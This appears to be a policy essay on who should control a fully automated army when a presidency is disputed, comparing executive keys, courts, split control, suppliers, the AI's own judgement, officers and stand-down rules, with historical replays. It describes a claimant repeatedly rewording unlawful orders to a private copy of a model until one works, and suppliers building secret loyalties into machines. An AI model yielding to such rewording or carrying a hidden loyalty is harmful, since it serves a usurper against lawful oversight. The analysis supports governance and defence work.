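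A test of whom a model obeys when command is disputed would need pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. Suppose testers give a model 100 cases in which Adler is the sitting president and Brandt is the challenger, and another 100 in which they swap places. In each set, the model obeys the sitting president 90 times. It has then obeyed the sitting president in 180 of 200 cases, and would nearly always help a president who had lost an election and refused to leave. If testers counted only by name, the model would look impartial, because it obeyed Adler and Brandt 100 times each.

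Testers could then vary the evidence, for example by adding a court ruling for the challenger and then a forged ruling, to see whether the model tells the two apart. They should also vary the order, from guarding a building to shooting at a crowd, because a model may refuse the worst orders from either claimant while reliably helping one of them keep control of the palace.

A high rate of refusal would be less reassuring in a machine than in an officer corps, because someone could keep rewording an order to a machine, while a general who kept asking a colonel to join a coup would probably be arrested. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful order in 90 per cent of the ways someone might word it, and that each wording succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one of five wordings works is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41. With twenty wordings it is about 0.88.

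If Adler has her own copy of the model, she can make these attempts in private, months before the election. A wording that works on her copy will probably work on every unit that runs the same model. She would then know how the army will respond to an order before she gives it, which no president has ever known about an army of people.

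## Who could take over the arbitration role

When it is disputed who is president, an army of people can decide whom to serve even if no law tells it how. An automated force would need a rule, set in advance, about who may issue, change or cancel its authorisation key. Without such a rule, it would keep following orders from whoever held the key when the dispute began.

At least seven arrangements could replace the officers who have settled such disputes in Brazil, Turkey and Thailand. No state has tried any of them with a fully automated force, so the answers in this table are inferences.

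| Who or what settles it | Can the decision take effect? | Speed | Party to the dispute? | Who could capture it? | If nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sitting executive | Yes, with the key in hand | Seconds | Usually | Anyone who controls the president or the key | The last orders stand |
| A court or legislature | Only if its decision changes the key | Hours to months | Often | Whoever appoints, arrests or disperses its members | The old key stays valid |
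| Several office-holders | Yes, if enough of them agree | Minutes to days | Some of them | Whoever can replace or detain enough of them | No new order is valid |
| The supplier | Only if it kept access to the machines | Minutes | No, but it has contracts to lose | Its owners, its government or an intruder | The old key stays valid |
| The AI's own judgement | Yes, directly | Seconds | No, but its trainers may be | Whoever trains it, updates it or feeds it information | Its default setting applies |
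| Human officers | Only if the machines need their consent | Hours | Not formally | Whoever appoints and promotes them | The machines wait, if the design requires consent |
| A stand-down rule | Yes, once something triggers it | Seconds | No | Anyone who can fake or hide a dispute | The old key stays valid |

### The president who already holds the key

Leaving control of an automated army with the sitting executive has advantages. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, reviews the arguments for giving one leader control of a country's nuclear weapons, and two of them also apply here. A leader under attack may have to decide extremely fast, and an enemy might hope to paralyse a group by eliminating one member whose consent it needs. Also, when officers rebel against a lawful government, sole executive control keeps the army under that government.

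The result is wrong in a self-coup, because the president is both a party to the dispute and the person who settles it. Engineers could partly fix this by making each key expire with the president's term. If Adler's term ended at noon, her orders would stop working then, whatever she had declared about the election. But she could use the machines before noon, or have a technician change the date. Someone would also have to issue the next key, and an expiry date wouldn't help them choose between two people who both say they won.

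### Courts and legislatures

A court is the obvious body to determine who lawfully holds an office, but judges have no troops, so their rulings on who is president have long depended on officers choosing to respect them. Automation could remove that dependence. If a properly signed ruling changed the key, the machines would switch to Brandt without any colonel's consent. The main objection is that judges might be too timid to use this power or too partisan to be trusted with it. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) notes that American courts have usually deferred to presidents who invoke an emergency or national security, with a few famous exceptions. Thailand's Constitutional Court is bolder, but the five prime ministers it has removed since 2008 all came from Thaksin's parties. Governments would also have a much stronger reason to pack a court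 that could redirect the army.

An elected legislature has a better claim than judges to choose a commander, and in parliamentary systems it already chooses the prime minister. It can also attach conditions to the machines before the state buys them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that Congress should do this because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. But during a crisis, a legislature is slow and its members are easy to disperse. Maurer cites the legal scholar John Dehn's objection that Congress, as a deliberative body, cannot stop an abuse of presidential power in real time and often lacks the will to try. Legislators can also act quickly and wrongly, as in 1964, when the presiding officer of Brazil's Congress declared the presidency vacant while Goulart was still in the country.

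### Split control and its nuclear precedents

Forethought recommends that orders to military AI either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need the approval of several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judicial veto. States already divide control of nuclear weapons in similar ways.

Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, describe the two-person rule, which requires at least two people to agree on a step involving nuclear weapons. They may have to make two movements at the same moment, or each enter half of a code. A state can also run separate chains of command for missiles and warheads.

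An authentication code shows that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, and an enabling code unlocks the missile or warhead. The American permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code.

These devices protect against a thief, a rogue officer or a forged message, but they work only if everyone already agrees who the president is. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry it out. The two-person rule divides that ability among several people, which makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it gives them no way to find out who has the authority. An authentication code shows only that someone has the code. If Adler and Brandt both had one, two launch officers could follow the rule and still obey the wrong president.

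In the United States, control of nuclear weapons is divided only below the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) states that he alone can authorise their use. He may consult military advisers, but they must then transmit and implement his order. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the system mainly guards against the weapons being used before the president has authorised it.

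An official who seems to have a veto may not have one. Wellerstein reports that William Perry, a former US defence secretary, confirmed that the secretary's role in a nuclear order is mainly advisory and that a determined president could easily bypass the secretary. Some commentators used to think that the secretary could stop a reckless order by refusing to pass it on.

### The Soviet briefcases in August 1991

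During the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, there was a dispute over who commanded the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Tsypkin (2004) reconstructs it in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, largely from the prosecutors' evidence.

Gorbachev, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase for authorising a nuclear strike. At 16:32 on 18 August the KGB cut nearly all communications for the officers who looked after Gorbachev's briefcase at his holiday residence. The next day the General Staff flew them back to Moscow with the briefcase, now useless because its memory was blank. The other two holders supported the coup.

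The succession rules required a backup briefcase to go to Vice-President Gennady Yanaev, the plotters' figurehead, if Gorbachev died or left office. Only the military could activate it, and Tsypkin finds no evidence that they did. Well-informed sources said the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force had agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow also deactivated the two remaining briefcases.

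The accounts do not fully agree. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* reports that the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, claimed he had made all three briefcases useless by changing the codes himself. He had supported a failed coup, so he had good reason to claim this. A colonel who ran the system told investigators that it could not work without the president's terminal, but the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission said the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike.

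Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the nuclear forces. That seems sound, but it was officers, not the barriers, who settled in practice whether Yanaev was the lawful president, by not giving him a working briefcase. They doubted that the coup would last and feared what Gorbachev or Boris Yeltsin might do to them afterwards. A machine that applied the succession rules mechanically might have activated Yanaev's briefcase based on the plotters' announcement that Gorbachev was too ill to govern.

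### How many people should have to agree

Requiring more people to agree to an order makes split control better at stopping unlawful orders, but it also raises the risk that a lawful order will be blocked. Nuclear planners have a similar problem because their weapons should always fire on a legitimate order and never without one, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma.

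Suppose five office-holders vote on an order to use the automated force inside the country. Each independently approves a lawful order with probability 0.8 and an unlawful one with probability 0.2. The last column shows the results if plotters have detained two of the five and the number of approvals required has not changed.

| Approvals needed | Lawful order passes | Unlawful order passes | Lawful order passes with two members detained |
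|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Requiring all five members to agree almost rules out an unlawful order, but it also blocks two-thirds of lawful ones and lets anyone who kidnaps one member disarm the government. Requiring three of five looks like a reasonable compromise. Designers should not lower the threshold when members are missing, because Adler could then detain the members who would have refused.

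These figures are too optimistic if the office-holders belong to the same party or owe their jobs to the same person. If the defence minister and the army chief had to agree, Adler and Brandt could each appoint a minister and a chief who would. Split control can therefore help in a disputed command only if some office-holders hold their posts independently of both claimants.

Putting every order in a war to a vote would also be far too slow. A more practical design would leave ordinary military orders to the commander and require several approvals to change the key or use the force in the capital. Speed may matter less than supporters of a single commander fear. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that potential enemies regard nuclear states that make decisions collectively as less credible. That finding is about deterring foreign enemies, so it gives only indirect reassurance about a coup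 at home.

### Suppliers, divided procurement and caps

A supplier could cancel a key within minutes if it had kept a way into the machines it sold. Its managers would then face the colonel's question, and they have less right to answer it than he does. Since June 2026, American policy has been to stop suppliers from disabling systems that troops depend on, so a supplier that did this in the United States would be breaking its contract.

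*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a design that lets the state replace one company's model with another's. This would protect an elected government from a company that tried to dictate policy. It would also allow Adler to replace a model that refused her orders.

Forethought wants governments to develop military systems using AI from several independent companies. Suppose four companies each built five of a country's twenty automated units. A company that had built a secret loyalty into its machines would control five units instead of twenty. If a claimant needed sixteen units, a single company able and willing to disable its machines would leave her with fifteen.

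The division has to be real, because four drone makers that all used the same AI model, or the same software for checking orders, could build machines with the same hidden loyalty. Even a real division would not constrain a president who lawfully holds the keys to all four companies' machines.

To address that problem, Forethought proposes capping the military AI any one person can direct, so that nobody directs enough to stage a coup. Suppose the cap is four of the twenty units, and five directors have four units each. Adler needs four of the five directors to get her sixteen units. If each complies independently with probability 0.7, her chance of success is 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5, or about 0.53. She would be certain to succeed if she directed all twenty units herself, and her chance would be 0.24 with twenty independent commanders.

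A cap has three weaknesses:

- If Adler can dismiss a director and appoint a more willing one the same afternoon, she has all five keys in everything but name.
- Most constitutions put one person in supreme command of all the forces, so the cap would have to limit the president as well as the generals.
- Nobody knows how many units are enough. Four may be plenty if the other sixteen stay in barracks.

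### The machine's own judgement

The best argument for letting AI judge its orders is that it could refuse a crime in every unit at once and has no career to protect. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents willing to break the law could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique, summarises the proposal's central demand, which is that agents refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve the people they work for. This follows the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that a human agent must obey the law whoever employs him. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe uses the term "AI henchmen" for the alternative, perfectly loyal agents that will break the law for their principal. The main objection is that an AI can know that murder is illegal without knowing who won an election. A model's mistake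 would also affect every unit that runs it, whereas a colonel's affects one garrison. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'I'm afraid I can't do that'* considers a compromise in which the weapon asks its commander "are you sure?" before proceeding, but this would not stop Adler, who would confirm the order.

### Keeping some officers

A state could automate its units but keep a body of officers who must consent before the machines act inside the country. The force would then not be fully automated.

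Having these officers in the room would not be enough. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* argues that human authority depends on the system's design. Staff must be able to reject the AI's output, see which model and data produced it, and send doubtful cases to a higher level. The output must also never trigger force by itself. This last requirement matters most in a constitutional crisis, because machines that act unless someone stops them would carry on if Adler's guards locked the officers out. Sending doubtful cases to a higher level is less helpful, since the highest level is the office in dispute.

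Maurer's proposed safe harbour law suggests what such a body should be able to do. A senior American officer who received an apparently unlawful or unconstitutional order would first advise against it. If the president would not listen or change course, the officer would report the order to the leaders of the armed services committees in Congress. Officers who resigned in good faith would keep their retirement benefits. The law would give officers no power to arrest civilian officials. Maurer wants to rule out the kind of action proposed to General Mark Milley in an open letter in August 2020, which advised him to have troops remove Donald Trump from the White House if he lost the election and refused to leave.

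Under such a law, the officers could refuse Adler's orders but could not install Brandt. This limit is sensible because refusing orders is easier for soldiers to justify than installing leaders, a power that Brazilian, Turkish and Thai generals abused. It also means the officers could not end a standoff.

Maurer expects dissenting officers to face two difficulties that would also affect this body. The president has the whole Department of Justice to write his constitutional arguments, while officers' lawyers have little experience of such crises. Other officers may also publicly disagree with those who refuse, which makes the refusal look partisan.

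A small body is also much easier to capture than an army, since Adler would need to replace nine people instead of hundreds of commanders. Fixed terms and several appointing bodies would slow her down. Foreign governments might also help, since Fujimoto and Benz suggest that under arms control, each country could insist that its rivals keep people in control of their weapons. A president would probably find it harder to abandon a treaty than to rewrite a directive.

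### Standing down while command is in dispute

A stand-down rule would avoid the need to choose a president. While two claimants disputed command, the machines would accept no new orders from either, except perhaps to repel a foreign attack. Neither claimant could then settle the dispute by shooting, and courts and legislatures would have time to act, which removes one of the main objections to relying on them.

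Someone still has to trigger the rule. If a rival claim were enough, any losing candidate could disarm the state by declaring himself president, and a foreign enemy might pay one to do it. If the sitting president had to confirm that a dispute existed, Adler would deny it. If a court had to declare the dispute, the rule would work only as well as the court. Someone would also have to decide when the dispute was over so that the stand-down could end.

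Designers also have to choose what the machines do when they lose contact with their commanders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists lost contact among the risks of military AI because a machine that is cut off can't receive a recall or new orders. If a machine stops whenever it loses the link, a plotter can disarm the government by jamming its signals. If it carries on, Adler can send it to the palace and then cut the link herself to block any stand-down order.

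A stand-down also favors one side, whichever already has what it needs or can get it without the machines. A robot cordon that stops accepting orders still blocks the palace gate, so Adler stays inside and Brandt stays outside. If only part of the force is automated, a stand-down also helps the side with more human soldiers. A time limit could reduce these effects. For example, the old key could expire after three days unless an independent panel renewed it. Without such a limit, a president who has lost an election has a strong reason to prolong the dispute.

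### Three replays

These replays are thought experiments that keep the people and dates of three real crises but replace the troops with a fully automated force or, where stated, a mixed one. Leaders with such a force might have behaved quite differently from the start, so the replays can test rules but cannot show what would have happened.

If Bolsonaro had held the only key to an automated force in Brasília in December 2022, he would not have needed the service commanders' support. If domestic operations had instead required approval from all three commanders, the two who refused to support him would have blocked him. If they had required approval from only one, Admiral Garnier's alleged offer of troops would have been enough.

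A panel that included the president of the Senate and the head of the Supreme Court would almost certainly have refused, since an early draft ordered the arrest of the Senate's president and two justices. The panel's members would have been parties to the dispute, but their refusal would only have let the handover proceed on schedule. A stand-down would also have helped Lula by letting the handover proceed. But a rule that applied only to rival presidents would not have taken effect in time, because Lula did not become president until January.

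During the coup attempt in Turkey on 15 July 2016, the plotters captured the General Staff headquarters and its chief, General Akar, but not President Erdoğan or Prime Minister Yıldırım. Suppose the forces had been automated and each of these three men had held one part of the key needed to command them. Erdoğan and Yıldırım could have kept control without Akar if any two parts were enough, but if all three were required, nobody could have given an order.

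That paralysis would have helped the government if the whole force had been automated, because the plotters would have had no jets or tanks, and the police and the crowds could have dealt with them. In a mixed force it might have been disastrous, because the government's machines would have stood idle while rebel pilots bombed parliament.

An AI that judged its own orders might have refused to bomb parliament. It would have had more trouble judging an order to close a bridge, because that order would have come from the real headquarters and looked like an ordinary response to a terrorist attack.

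In April 1981, General Sant held Bangkok while Prime Minister Prem escaped to the north-east with the royal family. Prem was also army commander, so a rule requiring the prime minister and the army commander to agree would have left the decision to one man. That would have helped the lawful side in this case, but a usurper could just as easily hold both offices.

If a cap had divided the machines by region, with Sant holding the key for Bangkok and Prem the key for the north-east, the two automated armies might have fought for the capital. The real revolt ended without a fight because Sant's much larger force lost morale once the palace backed Prem, but a message from the queen would not have discouraged machines. A stand-down would have prevented the battle but left Sant in possession of Bangkok.

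Thai law would have been a poor guide for a court or a law-following AI. Overthrowing the government was a crime, but the courts treated the orders of successful coup leaders as law. An AI trained on those precedents might have resisted Sant during his coup attempt but obeyed him if it had succeeded.

| Who or what settles it | Brasília, 2022 | Turkey, 2016 | Bangkok, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sitting executive | Helps Bolsonaro | Helps the government, unless the key is in the captured headquarters | Helps Prem, if he escapes with the key |
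| A court or legislature | Helps Lula, if its members act before their arrest | Probably too slow that night | Rebels hold the capital, and courts may later recognise them |
| Several office-holders | Helps Lula, if Congress or the Court has a veto | Helps the government if two of three are enough | Helps Prem, who holds two of the offices |
| The supplier | Could block the decree, if willing and able | Could cancel a captured key, if it knew in time | Could disable either side |
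| The AI's own judgement | Probably refuses to arrest justices, less surely a milder decree | Refuses the bombing, may obey routine orders | Helps Prem at first, then perhaps whoever wins |
| Human officers | Helps Lula if all three commanders must agree | Helps the government | Uncertain at first, then helps Prem |
| A stand-down rule | Helps Lula, if it starts before January | Helps the government, but helps the plotters if they have manned aircraft | Helps Sant, who already holds the city |

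Split control has the best record in these replays, but that is partly because hindsight makes it easy to choose the right office-holders and threshold. A designer in 1979 could not have known that one man would hold two of the offices, and a designer in 2015 could not have known that plotters would capture the chief of the General Staff but miss the president. The stand-down rule fails in Bangkok because rebels usually try to seize the capital before anyone can declare a dispute, which a designer could have foreseen.
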